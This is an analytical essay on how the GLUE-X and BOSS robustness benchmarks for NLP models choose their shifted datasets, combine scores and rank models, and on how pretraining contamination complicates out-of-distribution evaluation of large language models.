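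BOSS doesn't have this safeguard because it is a fixed suite. Its three rounds of ANLI and two rounds of DynaSent stay the same however much models change. The argument for updating benchmarks as models change therefore supports BOSS's preference for difficult data, but doesn't show that a fixed collection of such data will stay fair or useful.

### When better models score lower

When a large drop in score is enough to admit a dataset, a benchmark can end up with one like AdvCivil, on which scores fall steadily as scores on the training dataset rise. AdvCivil is the only one of BOSS's 15 shifted datasets with this pattern. On the other two toxicity datasets, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, the two scores rise together.

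For example, T5-3B scored 21.03 on Civil Comments and 75.94 on AdvCivil with instructions alone. After training on Civil Comments, it scored 86.32 and 60.75. The reversed mix of labels in AdvCivil probably explains much of this. Whatever the cause, Yuan and colleagues' difficulty criterion can't detect the problem, because a better-trained probe has a larger drop on AdvCivil, which makes the dataset look like an even better choice.

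AdvCivil also affects BOSS's comparison of methods. FreeLB, which Yuan and colleagues rate the most effective of the five, gains an average of 0.92 points over plain fine-tuning on the 15 shifted datasets. Its largest gain, 6.08 points, is on AdvCivil, while its score on Civil Comments falls by 1.52, as expected from the negative relation. Its second-largest gain, 3.88 points, is on ContractNLI, whose contracts may be too long to fit in the model's input.

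Without these two datasets, the average gain is only 0.29 points. Even the gain on AdvCivil may be due to chance, since the paper reports two scores for the plain model on that dataset, and they differ by 6.80 points.

### Selecting with more than one model

Recent benchmarks still select questions by model failure, often using several models. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, keeps the 100 multiple-choice questions that the evaluated models, as a group, missed most often, and describes this as standard practice in benchmark design. But it ranks the same models whose mistakes were used to choose the questions, so a model released later has an advantage over them.

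*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) aimed for a quota of 50 questions per attribute, such as gender, that drew biased answers from each target model. This gives each model's failures roughly equal weight. The paper also notes that many excluded questions were relevant and well made, but happened not to draw a biased answer from the target model.

*ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, adds human review. Its designers tried 2,200 questions on four models and set aside the 1,013 that at most half of the models got right. All four models failed on 147 of these. Models may fail a question because it is difficult, but also because it is ambiguous or has a wrong answer key, so the designers reviewed all 1,013 by hand.

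*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows that one model's failures can be a poor guide to another's. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from a judicial examination and removed those that a model could answer from the options alone. When given only the options for the remaining questions, that model scored 20.4%, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% under the same conditions.

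Phang and colleagues recommend testing with a wide range of models and measuring a dataset's difficulty with models other than the one used to build it. BOSS could follow this advice by using several probes of different architectures to choose datasets and, when ranking a model, leaving that model's scores out of the selection. Each extra probe would need five fine-tuning runs, one per task, and testing on the 31 candidates. Filtering with stronger models favoured examples with doubtful labels regardless of the filter's architecture, so several probes could still agree on such examples, and people would have to check the labels as well.

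## Whether results from different suites can be compared

The headline scores of GLUE-X and BOSS aren't directly comparable, because the choice of shifted datasets affects them far more than the choice of model. T5-large loses about 12 points on GLUE-X's inference sets and 44 on BOSS's, although it is trained on MNLI in both suites. Changing the test sets can also change which model or training method looks best, and whether models with higher reference scores do better on shifted text.

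### The same model in both suites

Natural language inference offers the closest comparison. Both suites train on MNLI and take the reference score from the same examples, MNLI's matched validation set. Both also report results for T5-large:

| | GLUE-X | BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted datasets | MNLI-mismatched, SNLI, SICK | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| Reference score | 88.83 | 89.40 |
| Average shifted score | 76.36 | 45.52 |
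| Drop | 12.47 | 43.88 |

The reference scores are nearly equal, so the 31-point difference in shifted scores must come almost entirely from the test sets. By comparison, the best and worst of GLUE-X's 19 fine-tuned models differ by only 7.92 points on its inference sets. (GLUE-X's T5-base scored 86.55 on MNLI, which suggests that the BOSS model, whose size the paper leaves unclear, was T5-large.)

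Yuan and colleagues would have reported a much smaller drop if they had chosen the three easiest of their candidate datasets, SNLI, BioNLI and DocNLI. Their MNLI model averaged 80.21 on those three, so it would have lost 9 points instead of 44. They rejected SNLI, on which the model scored 87.32, but GLUE-X includes it.

The SNLI score also helps to explain GLUE-X's result. GLUE-X gives one shifted score for all three inference sets. That score can't be an average over all the examples, because 97% of them are from SNLI, which would pull the average close to 87. If it is a plain average of the three datasets' scores, and T5-large scores about 87 on SNLI and 89 on MNLI-mismatched, then T5-large must score only about 53 on SICK. SICK is the most distant of the three by MMD, and MNLI-mismatched is the closest. So GLUE-X's claim that scores fall as distance grows may hold within this task, although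 two of the three scores are estimates.

Sentiment results are harder to compare because GLUE-X trains on SST-2, which has two labels, and BOSS trains on Amazon reviews with three. ELECTRA-large, the best fine-tuned model in GLUE-X, scores 94.67 on the shifted reviews (an appendix still has the preprint's 95.14), while BOSS's T5 model scores between 47.38 and 75.16. The choice of model explains little of this gap, because T5-large scores 93.83 in GLUE-X.

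Guessing is right half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Rescaling a score s to (s − g) / (100 − g), where g is the score for guessing, adjusts for this by making guessing 0 and a perfect score 1. T5-large then gets 0.88 in GLUE-X and 0.36 in BOSS, so the number of labels alone can't explain the difference. But the rescaling doesn't adjust for neutral texts being harder to classify.

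The results are much closer on the review sites that both suites' designers tried. BOSS's model trained on Amazon reviews scored around 90 on both IMDb and Yelp, which GLUE-X uses as shifted sets. BOSS's low sentiment scores therefore come mainly from the datasets its designers kept.

### How GLUE-X combines its scores

GLUE-X summarises each model's results in three ways. The average is the mean of the eight task scores. The relative decay is the share of the reference score that the model loses:

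decay = 100 × (reference score − shifted score) / reference score.

For ELECTRA-large, this is 100 × (89.18 − 74.62) / 89.18, or 16.33%. The Friedman rank is a model's average place across the eight tasks. Among the 19 fine-tuned models, ELECTRA-large comes first in four tasks, second in one, third in two and fifth in one, so its Friedman rank is (4 × 1 + 2 + 2 × 3 + 5) / 8 = 2.13. T5-large is next with 2.38.

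Decay and the score on shifted data can rank models differently. T5-small has the fifth-lowest decay, 18.57%, and ELECTRA-base has the fifth-highest, 21.11%, yet ELECTRA-base scores higher on the shifted data, 67.78 to 65.43. Its decay is larger because its reference score is also higher. Someone choosing a model for new text should usually prefer ELECTRA-base.

The Friedman rank avoids mixing different scales, such as CoLA's Matthews correlation and the other tasks' accuracy, but it doesn't reflect the size of a lead. BART-large beats ELECTRA-large on QNLI by 0.01 points, which lowers ELECTRA-large's rank as much as losing to one model by ten points would.

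The average, by contrast, can depend heavily on one task. The table shows what happens when some tasks are left out:

| Tasks left out | People | ELECTRA-large | T5-large | People's lead over ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.14 | 74.62 | 72.81 | 5.5 |
| SST-2 | 78.40 | 71.76 | 69.81 | 6.6 |
| MRPC | 80.26 | 75.29 | 72.84 | 5.0 |
| CoLA | 83.17 | 79.88 | 79.46 | 3.3 |
| CoLA and QQP | 83.95 | 80.32 | 80.66 | 3.6 |

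CoLA's only shifted set is Grammar Test, whose labels may not follow CoLA's rule. Leaving out CoLA shrinks the human lead from 5.5 points to 3.3, while leaving out any other single task gives a lead between 5.0 and 6.6. ELECTRA-large's lead over T5-large also shrinks without CoLA, from 1.8 points to 0.4, and T5-large moves ahead if QQP is left out as well.

The human scores in this table come from the main results of Yang and colleagues. Their appendix reports different human scores, which average 81.31. The choice matters most on QQP, where people lead ELECTRA-large by 1.2 points using the main scores and by 8.2 points using the appendix scores.

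### Whether better models do better on shifted text

The choice of datasets can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. Researchers often plot models' shifted scores against their reference scores. If the points lie on a rising line, improving a model on its training dataset should also improve it on shifted text. Yang and colleagues found a linear relation in most cases, but Yuan and colleagues found straight lines, bent lines and V shapes.

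The suites differ most on inference. In GLUE-X's published results, the 19 models' scores on MNLI and on the shifted sets have a correlation of 0.98, and each additional point on MNLI corresponds to about one additional point on the shifted sets. In BOSS, which also uses MNLI for training, scores on the shifted sets first fall and then rise as MNLI scores increase.

Harder test sets may explain part of this, but GLUE-X and BOSS also plotted different models. GLUE-X's models are all fully trained, and their MNLI scores range from 81.93 to 89.50. BOSS includes models at early stages of training and models trained on few examples, so its MNLI scores range from about 30 to 90. If the V turns upward at an MNLI score below 82, GLUE-X's models might show a rising line on BOSS's datasets too. Testing them on ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI would show whether they do.

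The V is also shallow on ANLI, where the plotted scores stay between about 28 and 38, close to the roughly 33 that guessing would give. So most of the plot shows models that have learned very little that helps there.

The boundaries between the patterns also depend on judgement. BOSS's sentiment plots contain a flatter line, mainly for T5-small, and a steeper one for the larger models. Yuan and colleagues classify this as linear, but they classify question answering, which also has two slopes, as piecewise linear.

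A change of test sets may have reversed the MRPC result in GLUE-X. The paper describes the relation as weak for MRPC and QQP, and even inverse for MRPC, but its published scores have correlations of +0.60 for MRPC and +0.71 for QQP. The descriptions probably date from the preprint, which used different shifted sets.

Research on images has produced similar disagreements. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong linear relations between accuracy on the original and shifted test data for several kinds of images, including satellite and wildlife photographs, across many architectures and amounts of training. The relation was weaker on some artificially altered images and on the tissue images in Camelyon17.

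Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. They found a clear linear rise in shifted scores with reference scores for only some pairs. For others, models with almost the same reference score had very different shifted scores, all models failed on the shifted data, or the two scores had no clear relation. They found no pair where shifted scores fell systematically as reference scores rose.

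Teney, Oh and colleagues did find this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They trained 1,000 classifiers that differed in their random starting points and length of training. Among classifiers built on the same pretrained network, those with higher reference scores tended to have lower shifted scores. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all the networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. Both plots used the same dataset, so the pattern was hidden only by which models were included.

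Yang and colleagues cite the paper by Teney and colleagues as evidence that dataset selection matters, but that paper explains the earlier results mainly by model selection. Datasets matter too, and Teney and colleagues found inverse relations to some extent on four of five further datasets. They expect such relations mainly under severe shifts. They also point to an earlier study that found inverse relations on three inference benchmarks with severe shifts and a positive relation on question-answering data with milder shifts. By this account, a suite that selects for large drops, as BOSS does, is more likely than GLUE-X to show bends and reversals.

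A falling line can also have other causes. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one. A reversed mix of labels can also produce one, and probably does on AdvCivil.

### Adjusting for the reference score

One way to make suites more comparable is to ask whether a model does better on shifted data than its reference score predicts. Researchers call the difference effective robustness:

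effective robustness = shifted score − f(reference score),

where f is a line or curve fitted to the scores of many models on the same pair of datasets. If a test set is 20 points harder for every model, the fitted line is 20 points lower and each model's effective robustness stays the same. The measure therefore removes difficulty that affects all models equally, which a simple drop in score can't do.

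On GLUE-X's MRPC task, a fitted straight line predicts a shifted score of 63.2 for T5-small and 65.9 for ELECTRA-base. They actually score 71.63 and 59.49, so their effective robustness (actual minus predicted score) is +8.4 and −6.4. The other two T5 models are above the line too, by about 5 points. The T5 results may not show that T5 adapts better to new text, because the standard T5 models had already trained on labelled examples from QQP, one of the two shifted sets for MRPC.

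On MNLI, all 19 models are within a point of the fitted line, so none has much positive or negative effective robustness. The large differences on MRPC are of little use for predicting how the same models do on natural language inference.

Effective robustness also depends on which models researchers use to fit the line. A straight line fitted to GLUE-X's strong models would poorly predict the performance of the weak models in BOSS's plots. To compare effective robustness across suites, researchers would need to test the same models on both.

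Even then, a model's effective robustness on one dataset may not carry over to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, 2025) tested this with the open model families OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned the models on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and tested them on seven shifted inference sets at many points during training. For each set, they used the model's reference score to predict its shifted score, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They then checked whether a model that was scoring higher than predicted on one set was also doing so on the others.

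Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent correlation between results on different shifted sets. Results on two sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models didn't give more consistent results. The team concludes that researchers should use several shifted sets, since success on one doesn't imply success on the rest.

In the study's unadjusted scores, which model does better depends on which suite's test set is used. After training on MNLI, the largest OPT model beat the largest OLMo2 model 74.7 to 53.7 on SciTail, which GLUE-X uses for RTE. On ANLI, which BOSS uses, the OLMo2 model won 68.3 to 53.0. Guessing would score 50 on both. The study covers only one task and uses very small training sets. Larger ones might give more consistent results.

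### Whether a ranking survives new test sets

Researchers often need only to know which model or method is best. A ranking can answer this even if the scores are specific to a suite, provided that the order stays much the same when the datasets change. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and D is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

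Yuan and colleagues don't report this measure, but their results allow a simple test. The table ranks plain fine-tuning and the five robustness methods by their average scores on BOSS's shifted sentiment sets, leaving out one dataset at a time:

| Dataset left out | Best method | Place of plain fine-tuning | Place of the ensemble | τ with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Focal loss | 3rd | 6th | 1 |
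| DynaSent | Focal loss | 2nd | 6th | 0.87 |
| SemEval | FreeLB | 4th | 6th | 0.47 |
| SST | Plain fine-tuning | 1st | 2nd | 0.20 |

The ranking is unstable. Leaving out SST moves the ensemble from last place to second and puts plain fine-tuning first. The other methods' scores are so close that small differences determine their order. BOSS's broader conclusion is more stable, since no method beats plain fine-tuning by more than about a point in any version.

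Recent benchmarks have begun to report how model rankings change when a data source is left out. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, does this for each of its five sources. Leaving out a set of Reddit posts changed the ranking most (τ = 0.758). About one pair of models in eight changed order, and GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth, but the top and bottom models stayed the same.

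Two rankings can have a high τ even when their top models differ. *BenchScope* (2026) combined six benchmarks into one ranking of a large collection of models. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than their weights did. Removing one benchmark produced a ranking with a τ of 0.946 against the original, but the leading model fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A robustness suite should therefore report changes in the leading models alongside τ.

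Scores can also depend on which examples are selected within a dataset. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) reweighted individual examples in four benchmarks, including ANLI. Scores shifted by as much as 10%, and some models moved by up to five places in the rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that changing the mix of subjects in sets of 1,000 questions could change which model a user would select. Both studies suggest that the right mix depends on how people will use the model.

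These checks require enough datasets. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) uses one indicator for whether a model's rank holds when the datasets change and another for whether it holds when the scores are combined differently. If a task has only one dataset, the paper makes at most a conditional recommendation. By this standard, GLUE-X's results for CoLA, STS-B and QNLI support at most conditional recommendations, because each task has only one shifted set.

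Agreement between ways of combining scores can't make up for missing datasets. *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) found almost perfect agreement between these methods in a study of Slavic languages. But only one task, matching sentences with their translations, had enough datasets to test whether the ranking also stayed the same when the datasets changed.

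Some ranks will also change by chance when a test has fewer examples. To allow for this, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) builds new versions of a benchmark from questions that don't unusually favour one family of models, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. It then compares the resulting rankings with those from random selections of questions. A similar comparison could show whether leaving a dataset out of BOSS changes the ranking more than chance would.

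Reporting every dataset's score separately makes most of these checks possible. BOSS does this, but GLUE-X's main results give only one shifted score per task, so readers have to infer the low score on SICK. Both suites use MNLI as training data, so researchers could test the same fine-tuned models on all six of their shifted inference sets without new training. They could then check whether the ranking holds for each of the 20 possible combinations of three datasets.

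## Whether the chosen sets are still shifted for large language models

Shift depends on what a model was trained on, so outsiders can't measure it for a large language model whose developers keep the pretraining text secret. That text may include the test set. Both suites' designers acknowledged this in 2023. Researchers have since tried using newer data, rewording sentences and measuring distance from fine-tuning prompts, each of which solves part of the problem. The suites are still suitable for models that researchers fine-tune themselves on known data, though pretraining complicates those results too.

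### Distance and drop without a training dataset

BOSS reports a similarity score of 24.74 between the Amazon reviews and the SemEval tweets. For the T5 model, which was trained on the Amazon reviews, the score measures how similar the test data is to the training data. But gpt-3.5-turbo did not learn sentiment analysis from those reviews in particular. Its pretraining data probably included many product reviews and many tweets, in unknown proportions, so for this model the score only measures how similar the two test sets are to each other.

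Publishing the pretraining text wouldn't rescue the formula. Suppose a corpus covers k equally common subjects whose embeddings e₁, …, eₖ have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. The centroid is (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k, which has length 1/√k, so its cosine with any one subject is

(1/k) / (1/√k) = 1/√k.

If the corpus covers 100 subjects, a test set about one of them gets a similarity score of 10, even though one in every hundred texts in the corpus is of exactly that kind. The score is low because a single average can't represent such a varied corpus.

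*Contextures* (2025), a theory of how models learn representations, treats the shift for large language models as subpopulation shift, in which the test distribution covers only part of what the pretraining distribution covers. It argues that pretraining sets are so large that they are very likely to contain the test samples. On this view, contracts are a small part of the training distribution, and a designer should ask how rare they were in it. *Contextures* assumes this coverage without measuring it. A text written after pretraining can't be in the corpus, although similar texts can.

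The performance drop also changes meaning, because its formula, (A→A) − (A→B), needs a model trained on A. For a pretrained model M that wasn't trained specifically on A, a researcher can only calculate (M→A) − (M→B), the gap between its scores on the two tests. That gap depends on how hard the tests are and how much of each M has already seen. A gap near zero could mean that M handles both kinds of text well, or that it has seen the answers to the harder test.

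### How test answers reach a model

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, comes in degrees. SQuAD's passages are from Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in pretraining, but training on those passages doesn't expose a model to SQuAD's questions. Other sources contain more of the test material. SearchQA takes its questions and answers from J! Archive, a public website of quiz-show questions, and the exam questions in GLUE-X's Grammar Test also come from a public website. Dataset files are often online as well, with texts and labels side by side.

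Developers can also train on a dataset deliberately. The published list of training tasks for T0-3B, one of the models in the BOSS paper, includes AdversarialQA, which BOSS calls AdvQA. T0-3B had therefore already been trained on AdvQA's training questions when it scored 41.89 on that dataset, even though BOSS gave it no examples.

Even partial contamination can make a model look more robust than it is. If a model gets 70% of unfamiliar questions right and has memorised the answers to 30% of a test, it scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70 = 79%. The extra nine points don't measure how well it would handle new text of the same kind.

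A benchmark can give misleading results even if the pretraining data contains no exact copies of its examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but may still fail when its goals or the way people interact with it change. The work therefore treats contamination as a problem of distributions and not merely a measurement nuisance.

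### Two readings of the 2023 scores

Yuan and colleagues concede that they can't tell which of BOSS's datasets are out-of-distribution for large language models, and that contamination may have inflated the models' scores. The only shift they consider confirmed for these models is temporal, which requires test data released after the pretraining data was collected. They call for new datasets independent of the pretraining text.

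These are some of their results for gpt-3.5-turbo, which received instructions but no examples:

| Shifted dataset | Fine-tuned model | gpt-3.5-turbo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 47.38 | 74.46 | +27.08 |
| SearchQA | 37.47 | 64.38 | +26.91 |
| SemEval | 49.90 | 68.33 | +18.43 |
| ANLI | 36.19 | 46.84 | +10.65 |
| WANLI | 63.32 | 48.95 | −14.37 |
| NewsQA | 63.77 | 47.68 | −16.09 |
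| CoNLL | 69.10 | 51.36 | −17.74 |

Overall, gpt-3.5-turbo beat the fine-tuned models on 8 of the 15 shifted datasets and on none of the five training datasets. It may have generalised better, because its broad pretraining included opinions in many styles while the T5 model had learned the task from one shop's reviews. Alternatively, it may have seen some of the test material before.

Good results on SearchQA fit both readings, since a model could have recalled the answers from J! Archive or simply learned many facts. On CoNLL and NewsQA, gpt-3.5-turbo did worse than the fine-tuned models, even though both datasets had been public for years. If it had seen them, that didn't make up for its other disadvantages, such as having to work out the expected form of an answer from instructions alone.

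Publication dates offer a rough test for prior exposure. Four of the shifted datasets, AdvCivil, ToxiGen, WANLI and E-NER, came out in 2022 or 2023, while ChatGPT's training text reportedly ends in 2021. If prior exposure explained most of gpt-3.5-turbo's success, the model should have done clearly worse on these four. It beat the fine-tuned models on two of them and on 6 of the 11 older datasets, about the same rate. Four datasets are too few to be conclusive, and AdvCivil's label mix probably affected one of the two wins.

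A recent release date also doesn't guarantee that a dataset is shifted for a model. AdvCivil consists of altered versions of comments that were already public. GPT-3 generated text for both WANLI and ToxiGen, so their style may not be new to later OpenAI models.

The reference scores are also hard to interpret. On Amazon, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85.63, barely above a T5-3B model without fine-tuning, which scored 84.55, probably by giving nearly every review the same label.

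Yang and colleagues are more cautious about their GPT results, which they put in an appendix and describe as "just for reference". They tested text-davinci-003 (which they call GPT-3) and gpt-3.5-turbo (GPT-3.5) on 1,000 items per task, using prompts that included one example per label from the GLUE data. They warn that the models' training text may include GLUE-X's datasets, and that comparing these models with fine-tuned ones wouldn't be fair. They also consider how to define out-of-distribution generalisation for such models still under-explored.

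The suite's robustness measures are misleading for GPT-3.5. Its average fell from 78.39 on GLUE to 66.90 on the shifted sets, a relative decay of 14.7%, compared with 16.33% for ELECTRA-large, the lowest decay among the fine-tuned models. By this measure GPT-3.5 would be the most robust model in the suite, although it scored lower than ELECTRA-large on both GLUE and the shifted sets. GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned on GLUE for the comparison, so it had less of an advantage there to lose.

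(The appendix also understates ELECTRA-large's lead. It gives that model's shifted average as 69.68, the figure from the preprint, but the eight scores in the same row average 74.68. The lead over GPT-3.5 is then 7.8 points instead of 2.8.)

Results on individual tasks aren't clear evidence of contamination either. GPT-3.5 scored 95.92 on the shifted sentiment sets, slightly above its 95.75 on SST-2, and those review sets had long been public. But it scored only 30.77 on Grammar Test, whose exam questions were also online.

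### Newer datasets

One response is to test on data too recent for the model to have seen. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), five of whom had also worked on GLUE-X, state in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* that GLUE-X can't measure ChatGPT's out-of-distribution robustness because the model may have trained on all of GLUE. They looked for datasets released after 2021 and chose two from 2022, Flipkart (product reviews) and DDXPlus (medical cases with 50 possible diagnoses).

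ChatGPT's F1 score on Flipkart was 60.6, level with a version of DeBERTa that has 435 million parameters. On DDXPlus it scored 20.2, just ahead of text-davinci-003's 19.6. The tests were small, with 331 Flipkart reviews and 100 DDXPlus medical cases, so the 0.6-point difference on DDXPlus means little.

Wang and colleagues call the datasets they chose by release date "out-of-example", meaning that the particular items weren't in the training data. They concede that the datasets may not be out-of-distribution, because product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects on the internet, and they recommend looking for rarer domains. BOSS's designers would have had a similar objection to Flipkart, since its text source, product reviews, is the same as Amazon's. The date requirement applied only to this half of the study. To test robustness to adversarial examples, Wang and colleagues used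 ANLI, which was already several years old.

A recent release date keeps a test set out of training data only until developers next collect data. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) reused Flipkart and DDXPlus to test two Llama 2 models and Mixtral, all released in 2023. Both datasets were public before then, so the original reason for choosing them no longer clearly applied. They state as an assumption that both datasets are out-of-distribution for these models. They suggest that Flipkart's domain is probably underrepresented in training data, while Wang and colleagues had described product reviews as common online. Neither claim can be checked without the training data.

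The published version of GLUE-X also includes Flipkart as a shifted set, although Flipkart was first chosen for testing ChatGPT because GLUE-X was unsuitable. Its usefulness for either purpose depends on the model under test.

### Reworded sentences

Another response is to change familiar test items instead of finding new ones. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform used to examine more than 50 language models for safety and security. The platform's out-of-distribution test comes from DecodingTrust, an earlier benchmark, and rewrites SST-2's film-review sentences by changing words or the style of the whole sentence. The test has 9,592 items, eleven times the 872 sentences in SST-2's development set, which would fit one original and ten altered versions of each.

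This method needs no training dataset, because the shift is between an original sentence and its altered version. The content and correct label stay the same if the rewriting preserves the sentiment, so the model's loss on the altered versions shows its sensitivity to wording. A model that had only memorised SST-2's labels might also fail to recognise the altered versions.

But the altered sentences aren't necessarily less familiar to the model than the originals. The critics in SST-2 write in a clipped style, and a rewritten remark may be in a style that is more common on the web. The altered sentences also become public, so later models can train on them. The test covers a narrower range of changes than BOSS, whose tweets, contracts and quiz questions differ from the training data in much more than wording.

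The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still lists BOSS among the notable suites for out-of-distribution testing. But only the developers of a closed model such as GPT-4 can compare the BOSS test sets with its training data.

### Measuring from a known starting point

Researchers who don't know a model's pretraining data can measure shift relative to the data from a later training stage that they control. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three open models on prompts that users had sent to OpenAI models and the replies they received. They then tested the models on prompts from later months, other groups of users, or other places.

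For each test, a second model, the oracle, was also trained on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o then compared the two models' replies to the same prompts and picked the better reply each time. The comparison therefore resembles a target drop.

They measured similarity between the training and test prompts with MAUVE, where values near 1 mean similar collections. The results, averaged over the three models, were:

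| Test prompts | MAUVE | Model loses to the oracle | Model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| From later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| From another group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| From another place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples of the prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.96 with one another, so all three kinds of test involved a measurable shift. In the monthly comparisons, distance and losses both tended to grow with the time gap.

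Distance predicted the losses poorly across different kinds of shift, though. Prompts from another group of users were slightly closer to the training data than prompts from later months, but had twice the loss rate. This may be partly because the model and its oracle both trained on earlier months in the monthly tests, so their training data overlapped, while in the other tests each trained on a different group or place. Language may also explain some of the distance between places. The researchers kept only English prompts, but their example of a prompt from Paris is in French.

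Seegmiller and Preum list Yuan and colleagues' work on BOSS among evaluations that assumed a shift without measuring it. This is unfair to the results for fine-tuned models, because BOSS reports SimCSE distances from the datasets used to fine-tune them. The criticism is reasonable for gpt-3.5-turbo, since Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune it on those datasets for the comparison.

A designer might instead ask the model itself how unexpected a text is. Perplexity measures this from the probability that the model gives each token, or piece of a word, after the ones before it:

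perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)),

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the text. If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Higher values mean that the text surprises the model more, and nobody needs to see the pretraining data to calculate them.

Seegmiller and Preum found that perplexity separated the shifted prompts from random samples less clearly than the other measures did. They suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts had high perplexity. The models still performed worse than their oracles, so text with low perplexity can come from a distribution on which a model performs worse. Low perplexity could also result from a memorised test item or a common phrase, and it does not show whether the model has seen the right label.

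*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that true out-of-distribution datasets are hard to define for heavily pretrained models, so it instead trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typos. Because the pretraining data is known, the experimenters know that typos are new to this model, and they can control the amount of shift by adding one typo to each of a chosen percentage of the words. However, a result for a model trained only on simple stories may not hold for one trained on much of the web.

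If a larger model's pretraining data is public, a designer could search it for long exact matches with each test item, then check whether the answer appears nearby. The data is public for OLMo2, one of the model families in the study by Boglioni and colleagues. Reporting the model's score separately for matched and unmatched items would show how much contamination might matter. But this search would miss paraphrases and translations, and it can't be done for closed models.

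Even a complete search would only compare texts. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that part of a shift lies in variables that models can't capture from the text. "Great service, as always" might be sincere from one group of customers and sarcastic from another. If a company starts receiving more messages from the second group, the right answers for the same words change, which is a concept shift that text distances miss.

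### Models fine-tuned on known data

BOSS and GLUE-X were built mainly for models fine-tuned on a known dataset, and people still use such tests. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026), which studies training smaller models to imitate larger ones, uses MNLI, SST-2 and SQuAD as training datasets. Its shifted sets include SNLI, HANS, Yelp, SemEval and NewsQA, all of which appear in BOSS or GLUE-X. It treats SNLI as a shift in register, although BOSS excluded SNLI as too similar to MNLI.

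Semantic distance and performance drop keep their original meanings for large language models. Pretraining on web text didn't remove the shifts, since the T5 model still lost more than 40 points on DynaSent and SemEval.

The reply is that these models' pretraining data overlaps with the test sets too. T5 was pretrained on a large web crawl, which may well have included film reviews like IMDb's. The standard T5 models also trained on labelled examples from MNLI and SQuAD before anyone fine-tuned them for a robustness test. If *Contextures* is right about the coverage of pretraining data, a good score on a shifted set may show only that the model had already trained on similar text.

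Earlier exposure to text like the test set affects some comparisons more than others. BOSS compares five robustness methods that mostly started from the same pretrained model, so this exposure should have helped them about equally, and their scores can still show which method does best. GLUE-X compares 19 models pretrained on different data, so a model may lead because its architecture generalises better or because its pretraining included more text like the test.

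Testing a model before fine-tuning gives a partial check on whether the shifted set is already familiar to it. Before fine-tuning on Amazon, T5-3B scored 33.63 on DynaSent and 34.27 on SemEval, about what guessing would give, so it showed no sign of having memorised either set's answers. However, a model that can't follow the instructions might fail to reproduce answers it has memorised. A high score before fine-tuning would be a clearer sign that the set is familiar.
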